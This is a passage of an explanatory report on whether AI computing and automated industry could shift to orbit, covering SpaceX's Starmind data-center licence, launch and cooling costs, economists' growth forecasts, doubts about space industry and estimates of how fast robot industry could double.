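Stone concedes that if he controlled a Dyson swarm and an AI of roughly human ability, he would fear a superintelligent AI on Earth, though not Earth's economic might. A weaker actor would therefore need AI nearly as good as its rivals', as well as an early start. If its AI lagged behind, a rival might take over or stop the swarm while it was still small.

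## The view that AI computing moves to orbit within years

Stone's scenario starts with a company that has a commercial reason to build in space. Several companies think they already have one, since data centers in orbit wouldn't need a grid connection or a town's permission to build. Musk has made the boldest forecast, saying that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two, or perhaps three, years. Forethought examines this remark in its study of orbital data centers.

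### The companies and their plans

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. The FCC's notice of the application (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the power of its star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) makes the more ordinary case that sunlight and natural cooling in orbit would help meet surging demand for AI.

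The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). The FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and four of the six planned altitude bands are above this limit. Amazon, which has a competing satellite business, had called the application "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

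SpaceX's own dates are much earlier. Musk says the first satellite model, AI1, could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing gave 2028 as the earliest date (JBizNews, *SpaceX IPO Filing Warns AI Chip Shortage Could Limit Musk’s Plan*). AI1 would have solar panels 230 feet (70 metres) across and chips drawing 120 to 150 kilowatts on average (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*). Nvidia would supply the chips, and it worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computing platform for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

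A million satellites of that size would run 120 to 150 gigawatts of chips, which is less than 1% of the power the world uses now. SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts every year. At that pace, it would reach the licence's limit of a million satellites within eighteen months unless the satellites got bigger.

Its competitors have smaller plans. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites. Starcloud, a startup that raised $250 million in August 2026, has applied for 88,000. Google's Project Suncatcher, the design that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, would fly satellites carrying Google's own AI chips in tight formation. Google has booked one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets for the project (Jewett 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). China plans a "space cloud" by 2030,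 according to the consulting firm BCG.

The hardware flown so far is tiny by comparison. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model.

### The price of a kilogram in orbit

Forethought estimates that launching a kilogram costs about $1,500 today. Orbital data centers make little sense at that price. Nearly every plan to lower the price depends on SpaceX's Starship, which has a booster and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX intends to recover and reuse both.

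Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On its next flight, in mid-November, SpaceX caught a returning ship in the arms of its launch tower for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Each flight released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, a new model whose solar panels generate about 50 kilowatts per satellite. Together, the 52 satellites added about 2.6 megawatts, nearly 1% of the solar capacity in orbit.

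Forethought assumes a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, and estimates how launch costs fall as SpaceX reuses the rocket more often.

| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 1, ship 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster 10, ship 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Booster 10, ship 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
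| Booster 25, ship 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| Booster 100, ship 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

These are SpaceX's costs, and an outside customer would probably pay more. Propellant and ground operations set a floor of about $13 per kilogram.

In these estimates, the booster accounts for $60 million of the $90 million. A flight that recovered the ship but lost the booster, as in November, would cost about $68 million, or $450 per kilogram even with a full load, which is not much less than losing both. But SpaceX has plenty of experience with boosters and has reused one of its smaller Falcon rockets 33 times. The ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbital speed. Its underside gets hotter than 1,400°C, and the heat shield has to survive many such returns without expensive repairs.

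### One satellite, from kilograms to megawatt-hours

The main attraction of orbit is steadier sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, can stay in sunlight 90 to 95% of the time. Each square metre of its panels receives 1,220 to 1,290 watts on average. At a very good site on the ground, night, weather and the atmosphere cut the average to between 270 and 410 watts. The same panel therefore produces three to five times as much energy in orbit.

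Suppose a satellite has to supply its chips with 120 kilowatts, the lower figure for AI1, using panels like those on the Starlink V3. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon panels lose 8% of their output each year in orbit, which leaves 66% after five years. Allowing for 5% of its time in shadow, the satellite needs 192 kilowatts of panels at launch to still supply 120 after five years. The panels weigh 2.1 tonnes at 91 watts per kilogram and cost $144,000 at $0.75 per watt. Over five years the chips use 5,256 megawatt-hours.

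| Launch cost per kilogram | Cost of launching the panels | Panels and launch together | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $3.16 million | $3.30 million | $629 |
| $250 | $0.53 million | $0.67 million | $128 |
| $100 | $0.21 million | $0.35 million | $67 |
| $50 | $0.11 million | $0.25 million | $47 |

Forethought thinks that stripped-down panels could weigh less than half as much. They would bring the last figure down to about $27.

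Forethought calculates that a ground plant with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine for cloudy weather would also supply off-grid power at $128 per megawatt-hour. This is why Forethought puts parity with off-grid power at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. But it spreads the whole price of the ground plant over the first five years, although panels and turbines on Earth last for decades. If the same plant ran for 20 years with one replacement set of batteries, its power would cost about $43 per megawatt-hour before interest. The satellite would match that only if launch cost about $39 per kilogram.

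So $250 per kilogram is the launch cost at which a kilowatt of supply is as cheap to build in orbit as on the ground. That comparison still matters to a company that is short of capital, or one that expects its chips to be obsolete in five years and has no later use for the power plant. Forethought's other threshold is about $50 per kilogram, at which solar power in orbit would become cheaper than any present source on the ground. This threshold is more reliable because it uses lifetime costs for the ground sources.

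### Heat, dead chips and the full bill

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of an AI data center. At Forethought's price of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware in this satellite costs $3.1 million. Putting the panels in orbit would cost as much as that hardware at today's launch cost, but only 7% as much at $100 per kilogram.

The satellite also has to get rid of 120 kilowatts of heat. There is no air to carry it away, so it has to leave as infrared light. Forethought calculates the heat that each square metre of a flat, two-sided radiator can shed as

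P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴)

The first term is the infrared light the radiator emits from both sides, where ε is how well the paint emits infrared (0.92), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin. The second is the direct sunlight the white paint absorbs, where S is the intensity of the sunlight and α is the fraction absorbed (0.09). The third is light and heat from the Earth, which fills a fraction F of the radiator's view, reflects a fraction a of the sunlight that hits it and has an effective temperature T_E.

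Because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, a warmer radiator can be smaller. The formula gives 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. Forethought applies these figures to two panel designs, the warmer of which is also lighter, and gets about 175 and 360 watts per kilogram, including plumbing. The satellite would then need between 330 and 690 kilograms of radiator. The International Space Station's radiators, which date from the 1990s and run much colder, emit about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the satellite would need more than nine tonnes of radiator.

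The formula makes a small mistake by assuming that white paint reflects most of the Earth's infrared heat, as it does sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting for this lowers the result by nearly 50 watts per square metre. However, the formula also assumes that the radiator faces the Sun, and turning it edge-on would save about 120 watts. The physics therefore supports Forethought's view that cooling is affordable. BCG still lists cooling and maintenance in orbit as the two main bottlenecks, and nobody has yet flown radiators like these at the necessary scale.

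Maintenance is the more expensive problem. When Meta trained an AI model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. A technician can replace a broken part on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit is not replaced, and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes unused. Forethought assumes, based on Meta's experience, that 9% of chips fail each year, so that 38% have failed after five years. It raises the cost of launch and all the other hardware by 38% to compensate. If every one of Meta's failures had destroyed a chip, the annual rate would have been 17%. Nobody knows the rate in orbit, where there is less dust but more radiation.

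Forethought adds all this up for one gigawatt of computing over five years.

| Location and power supply | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off-grid solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
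| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Here Forethought spreads the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years, so the comparison is fairer than the one for power alone. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume equipment that is 17% and 54% lighter, respectively.

Computing in orbit costs 5% less than the cheapest ground option if launch costs $100 per kilogram, and 18% less if launch costs $50. The savings are modest because every option includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware. Even if launch and power were free, the savings couldn't exceed about 30%.

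Delay could matter more than any of this. Hardware that costs $25.6 billion and lasts five years loses about $5 billion in value each year, so leaving it idle for four months would cancel the saving in the $100 case. In much of the United States, projects wait up to five years for a grid connection. If SpaceX could get chips running in orbit sooner than its competitors could get power for theirs on Earth, it might choose orbit even at a higher price. But data centers on Earth can also start quickly if they generate their own power, as xAI's Memphis data center did when it came online in 122 days.

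Until links between satellites become much faster, orbital data centers would also be much better suited to running finished AI models, where each request is independent, than to training them. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, far too little for that. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second per link by flying satellites within about a kilometre of each other.

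### How much could fly, and how soon

Canales (2026) calculates in *Starmind* that US regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. Forethought expects each launch to carry a little under 4 megawatts of computing, so 145 launches would put about half a gigawatt into orbit each year. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 27,000 launches a year, or 75 a day. SpaceX expects to need only thousands of launches a year, which implies satellites with at least two and a half times as much power per kilogram. By Forethought's figures, launching a million 120-kilowatt satellites would take more than two centuries at 145 launches a year.

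Forethought sketches a slow and a fast scenario, both without transformative AI. In the slow scenario, SpaceX doesn't achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 Starships, each flying every six days, and their 1,095 launches that year carry about 4 gigawatts. In the fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives by 2027, at least 48 Starships are ready by early 2028, and the fleet makes more than 10,000 flights a year. Up to 100 gigawatts is running in orbit by the end of 2030.

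The first step on the fast path was for Starship to deploy V3 satellites in 2026, which it has done. The next step is much harder, since SpaceX has yet to recover both stages of the rocket from an orbital flight. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity will go there during the 2030s. It thinks chip supply may by then limit growth more than rocket supply. Transformative AI might bring the move forward, though Forethought says a rush to burn oil and gas on Earth could delay it.

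Canales, a satellite industry analyst, expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence. He reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. *Data centers in space*, by the energy consultancy Thunder Said Energy, estimates that it costs twice as much.

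The critics' figures may differ from Forethought's mainly because the two disagree about how cheap Starship will become. Forethought's slow scenario implies that satellites weigh about 41 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. If the launch cost in its $250 case rose to $475, the figure for a Starship that flies once, orbit would cost a little over one and a half times as much as a data center on the grid. At today's $1,500, it would cost roughly three times as much.

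SpaceX itself warned investors that its work on orbital computing and lunar industry "may not achieve commercial viability", according to a Reuters report cited by Gizmodo. Debris could also stop the build-out, regardless of cost. Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalogue of everything in orbit, told Scientific American that even a very small failure rate would leave many dead satellites in the way of the others. If 1% of a million satellites failed and could not be steered, there would be 10,000 dead satellites in orbit, more than half the number of active satellites today.

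### What would still come from Earth

Even if AI computing moved to orbit within years, it would extend industry on Earth without replacing any of it or creating an independent industry in space. SpaceX plans to make the solar panels for its data center satellites at a factory in Texas, and hopes to make chips with Tesla at another American plant.

This would remain true if most of the world's AI chips were in orbit. On Forethought's assumptions, if launches stopped, 38% of the chips would have failed within five years, and the solar panels would have lost a third of their power. The satellites would also be at the end of their design lives, and there would be no factory in space to build replacements.

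SpaceX said in its prospectus that it intended to build factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites from lunar materials, with chips shipped from Earth (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would then throw the satellites into space without rockets. Musk described the factories to investors in August 2026 (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

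Osmonbekov gives dates for NASA's lunar base but none for SpaceX's factories. NASA plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, then make the base livable for astronauts. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment. Musk gave a faster timeline in an interview covered by 卜 in *马斯克曝光SpaceX最新蓝图*, saying that people could land on the Moon in two or three years and that thousands could be living there in about ten. A satellite factory that opened there before the early 2030s would probably have to bring its own power supply.

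Such a factory could greatly reduce the cargo that leaves Earth. Panels and radiators make up more than half the mass of a satellite in Forethought's slow scenario, and they are much simpler to make than chips. But computing hardware is 73% of the cost in Forethought's $100 case, and most of that hardware would still come from Earth, as would the factory's machines unless the factory could copy itself. Until factories off Earth can make both chips and chipmaking equipment, a government that controlled the supply of either could stop computing in orbit from growing.

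## The view that neither will grow that fast

Davidson and Stone disagree about where the decisive growth would happen, but both expect robots to multiply much faster than any industry has grown so far. Most economists don't expect this, including some who think AI will become extremely capable. The doubts about space are stronger, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself even on Earth.

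### What economists forecast

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite two well-known forecasts from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7. Both forecasts used the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, complains that economists usually avoid asking what very capable AI would do, and that one widely cited forecast in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years.

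That complaint doesn't apply to the newest forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in 2050. The institute then asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. The median forecast rose only to 3.5%, a rate at which the economy would double every 20 years. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their 80% range for growth within it ran from 1% to 7%.

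Some who hold this view point out that electrification and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others say that power plants and robot factories take years to build, or that no developed economy has kept up double-digit growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 or 5% as a better baseline.

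These forecasts are of GDP, not of watts or numbers of robots. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI, a research group, that measured GDP might grow modestly for a while even as the world changed beyond recognition. Goods that become very abundant also become very cheap, so they make up a shrinking share of GDP. A forecast of 3.5% growth therefore doesn't strictly rule out a robot population that doubles every year. But several of the economists' reasons for expecting slow growth, such as construction times and shortages of energy and chips, are physical limits that would also slow the growth in robots.

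### Tasks that still need people

Jones and Tonetti have the most carefully worked-out version of the economists' case. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential, so the scarcest ones limit the total. Suppose machines took over tasks that account for a share s of GDP and did them in unlimited quantities. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't do so at all, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by a little under a fifth.

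This calculation assumes that people don't change jobs, and the result changes a lot if they do. If the replaced office workers moved into manual jobs, and were as numerous and as capable as the manual workers already there, manual labour would double and the same model would give a gain of about 48%. If machines and buildings also became unlimited, output would slightly more than triple.

Binder's reply to the objection depends on the same movement of workers. If people must still do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can help with it, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His reply also answers much of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which argues that people would still have to check AI's work and that this would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. By Binder's reasoning,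 output could still grow 100-fold if checking took up 1% of the work. These figures are generous, though, because they are right only if anyone can learn the last task. Few people could quickly learn to check the design of a chip factory, for example, though many could learn to wire a building.

Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, which would raise world energy use to about 380 terawatts. If the last tasks still needed people after that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. So the objection holds if some essential task can never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes this argument for physical work, but has to assume that such a task exists. Binder doubts that robot bodies will be the problem. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s,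 which shows that machines can do skilled manual work when something competent controls them.

The tasks that machines still can't do would be a much bigger obstacle off Earth. If these are one task in 20, a factory on Earth can hire people to do them, but a factory on the Moon would have to keep people alive there, control its machines from Earth, or leave the tasks undone.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends more on how soon machines take over most tasks than on whether they ever take over the last one. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and for most of this century it makes almost no difference whether some tasks always require people. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060, provided that no essential task always requires people.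 Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that the model understates growth with transformative AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he or she expects automation earlier than Jones does.

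### Slow adoption, bans and neighbours

Binder accepts that businesses will take time to adopt AI, but he thinks this can only postpone an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AI that can do human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a few more years of delay insignificant.

He is right about a delay that happens once, but a wait that applies to every new factory slows each doubling. The equation for the growth of collectors built from Mercury, r = g × e^(−rτ), also works for factories if τ is the wait for permission or a grid connection. An industry that would double every year without any wait doubles every two years if each new plant waits two years. If each plant waits five years, as some American projects already do for the grid, the industry doubles only about every three years, and ten doublings take 31 years instead of ten.

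Local opposition could easily cause waits like these, because people who live near a planned factory or power line only have to hold up the permit, not ban robots. Binder answers that if one American state keeps robots out through regulation, the factories will go to another state, and if the United States gives them up, China will gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the profits from breaking the ban would keep growing.

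That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against delay. Factories can move to places with looser rules, but they can't immediately take ports, power lines and suppliers with them. Some inputs, such as the most advanced chips, come from very few places, so strict rules there would slow growth elsewhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reached a similar view of regulation three years earlier. They reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth for Epoch, including production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to settle the question. They considered regulation one of the more serious arguments because it could be enough to prevent a tenfold acceleration, but they thought this would generally take lasting cooperation between countries.

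They also calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be. With no further improvement in technology, and ignoring wear and tear, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if the hardware to replace one worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output that people save and invest. At a saving rate of 20% the limit is about $15,000, which was also their rough estimate of the cost with 2023 chips. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and if equipment wore out at 30% a year the saving rate would have to double. Explosive growth was therefore plausible on ordinary assumptions, but not by a wide margin.

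### What nobody has done in space

The physicist Tom Murphy spent two decades bouncing lasers off reflectors that Apollo astronauts left on the Moon, and he now considers most plans for space to be fantasy. In *Space Case* (2025), a post on his blog Do the Math, he guesses that people have demonstrated perhaps 0.1% of what living off Earth would require.

Most of his evidence is about keeping people alive in space. In another post, Do the Math's *2025*, he points out that the International Space Station needs a supply rocket about every 45 days, recycles less than half of its oxygen and costs more than $1 million per person per day. Nobody has lived in a sealed habitat for more than 16 months without deliveries. He estimates that radiation on the surface of the Moon or Mars would double a person's lifetime cancer risk in about 25 years.

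This is a strong case against cities on Mars, but robots don't need oxygen or food and can't get cancer. Murphy himself said on the podcast The Great Simplification that there was "a night and day difference" between sending machines and sending people. He said a robotic mission to Mars can cost a few hundred million dollars, rather than a few hundred billion for a crewed one.

Some of his objections do apply to robots. He says companies that try to mine asteroids fail because the work is too hard and expensive, and that bringing an asteroid to Earth would take several asteroids' worth of fuel. In Do the Math's *Space-Based Solar Power*, he calls the expense and difficulty of collecting solar energy in orbit for use on Earth "incommensurate with the gains". But these are objections to sending metal or power back to Earth, and they are much weaker against a factory that turns asteroid metal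 into solar collectors and uses the power in space.

Murphy builds aircraft detectors from more than a hundred parts, and after the pandemic disrupted supplies he struggled to find a third of them. A robot factory in space would need far more kinds of parts, and any it couldn't make would have to come by rocket.

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, raises technical problems with making metal from asteroids. Metalworkers on Earth use water, air and gravity to separate useful minerals from rock, and asteroids have almost none of these. Magnets and electric fields might work instead, but nobody has used them in microgravity on an industrial scale. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings also requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through the chemistry of this loop step by step.

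He adds that none of it is physically impossible. He is also writing about probes that cross interstellar space and then copy themselves without help from Earth. A Moon base, by contrast, would have some gravity and could import its first furnace linings and any parts it couldn't make. Readers of his article replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which would need much less processing than ore.

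So Marinko's objections show how much work remains, but not that it can't be done. No part of industry off Earth has got past the demonstration stage. Scientific American's *NASA’s Hopes for Space Solar Power Are Looking Dim* notes that nobody has assembled anything as large as a solar power station in space, and that NASA's unprecedented projects always run late and over budget. AI might design a lunar smelter quickly, but somebody would still have to land it, run it and diagnose its failures.

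### Possible or likely

Murphy's broader complaint is that space enthusiasts assume that whatever physics allows will happen. Vasco Grilo makes a similar point about growth on Earth. When he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, he wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

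Binder's replies don't refute this objection. He uses data on what American industries buy from one another to estimate that output could double every year. That is the fastest rate for a fully automated economy that reinvests almost all its output. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. Binder argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, which is a reason to think fast growth is likely. But he doesn't put a probability on it, and his calculation assumes AI can already do human cognitive work.

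Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at "about even". They warned against high confidence either way, because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions they have been tested in. Trammell thinks growth ten times as fast as today's is more likely than not within 50 years, but he gives only even odds to growth much faster than that. Ten times today's rate is about 30% a year, well below Binder's annual doubling.

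These are all personal judgments, and more argument may not resolve the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

### If growth stays slow

If the sceptics are right about both Earth and space, Earth will keep its lead even if no one acts to protect it. Energy use on Earth is about 63,000 times the solar capacity in orbit and grows by about 1.3% a year. Capacity in orbit would take about 88 years to catch up if it doubled every five years, and about 51 years if it doubled every three.

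The sceptics could also be right about one place and wrong about the other, because industry faces different obstacles in each. Permits, waits for grid connections and local opposition slow factories on Earth but would hardly affect a smelter on the Moon, and the lack of a working lunar smelter doesn't slow a robot factory in Texas. If only the technical doubts about space proved correct, Earth's lead would grow even larger. But if robots worked well everywhere and only rules and public opposition held them back on Earth, companies would have a stronger reason to build in space, and Earth's lead could shrink much sooner.

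## How fast automated industry on Earth could double

Estimates of how long automated industry would take to double range from a few days to a couple of years. The slower estimates assume that robots run today's factories much as people do now, while the faster ones depend on equipment that nobody has built.

### About a year for the first robots

In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually nanotechnology (machines that build on the scale of atoms) replaces the robots.

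In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other sensors so that AI could watch and advise them. Forethought guesses that this would double each worker's output, better-run organisations would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. It rounds the total to tenfold and thinks this increase could happen within a few years.

Robots can start to copy themselves in the second stage, and Forethought estimates their first doubling time in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the figures are in billions in Forethought's note, evidently a mistake). If all that output were new factories and machines, manufacturing would take about two years to build as much capital as it already has. Forethought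 thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the time to a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer recovers that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the cost would have to be recovered in one year. Building the factory faster would also cost more. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years for these reasons, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

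Neither method is precise, and the note gives a doubling time of about a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. Forethought has also argued that robots could multiply faster than their earnings alone would allow, because such high returns would attract outside investment. Even with that investment, factories would still take time to build.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked at what has held back production of complicated goods. In 2025, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Output of robotic arms has been doubling only every eight years. But when the United States mobilised for the Second World War, annual growth in its fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar acceleration today would double yearly output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots every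 10 to 16 months, even with people running the factories.

Humanoids would start more slowly. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to grow, since it needs no clean rooms, and think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after demand takes off. An annual doubling would therefore be fast, but not much faster than people have managed in an emergency.

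Costs should then fall as production grows. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes a 20% fall with each doubling of production, as happened with solar panels. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a humanoid robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. Costs would halve about every three doublings of production, which is also Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole.

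Forethought uses this to argue that robots could eventually double within hours or days. It counts 30 doublings from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. That would be enough to make robots a thousand times cheaper. But power plants and steel mills start from a much larger base. World energy use can double perhaps nine or ten more times before the heat it releases stops further growth. Nine doublings would make equipment only eight times cheaper, so a doubling time that began at one year would fall to about six and a half weeks. Forethought acknowledges that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow their growth.

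### What industries need from one another

Both of Forethought's methods treat industry as a single thing that makes more of itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, instead uses input-output tables. These record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment each one owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points.

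Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. A machine in a mill makes four tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a workshop turns four tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. Each workshop machine needs one mill machine to supply it, so it takes two machines to build one more each year. The economy can grow at a continuous rate of at most 50% a year, which doubles it every 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall to 40% and doubling would take 1.7 years.

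It grows this fast only if half its machines are in mills and half are in workshops. If 90 of every 100 machines were in mills, the other 10 could build only 10 new machines a year, and most of the steel would go to waste.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate for any number of industries. With nothing set aside for consumers, everything the economy makes has one of three uses:

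x = Ax + Dx + rBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for equipment that wears out, and B the equipment it needs. The last term is the new equipment needed to grow at rate r. Only one value of r allows every industry to keep growing in balance, and this is the maximum growth rate. In the example without wear, it is 0.5.

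Binder's model uses 398 of the 402 industries in the American government's tables for 2017. He replaces workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing, keeps every production method the same, and runs factories day and night with realistic maintenance breaks. He then adds, one at a time, the things that slow growth.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
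| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume nearly half of what could be reinvested | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This seems to leave out construction delays, since it is twice the doubling time without those delays. The last row of the table is the better guide to an economy that also has to keep people well supplied.

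The results are fairly robust to changes in the inputs. Tables for other rich countries give similar rates. If buildings came into use after an average delay of two years, rather than six months, the economy would still double in about a year and a half. Costs matter more than Binder suggests, however. He writes that making robots and computing ten times as expensive would have no significant effect, but in his model it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

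### Starting from today's economy

Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now, but would make up 17% in an economy that grew this fast. Much of today's equipment is in shops, hospitals and offices and can't build factories. The United States is therefore like the toy economy with too few workshops.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the mix of industries could change if nobody's consumption fell. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. Of the important industries, electricity is the slowest to double, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. If the country saves half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Demolishing houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

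If the whole world followed this path, its energy use would double only twice in the first six or seven years. Earth's lead over industry in orbit would grow from sixteen doublings to eighteen.

The slow start is a problem for Forethought's first stage. Workers can't make ten times as many goods within a few years unless they also have far more electricity and steel, or use them far more efficiently. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double even with free labour, if factories keep their present hours.

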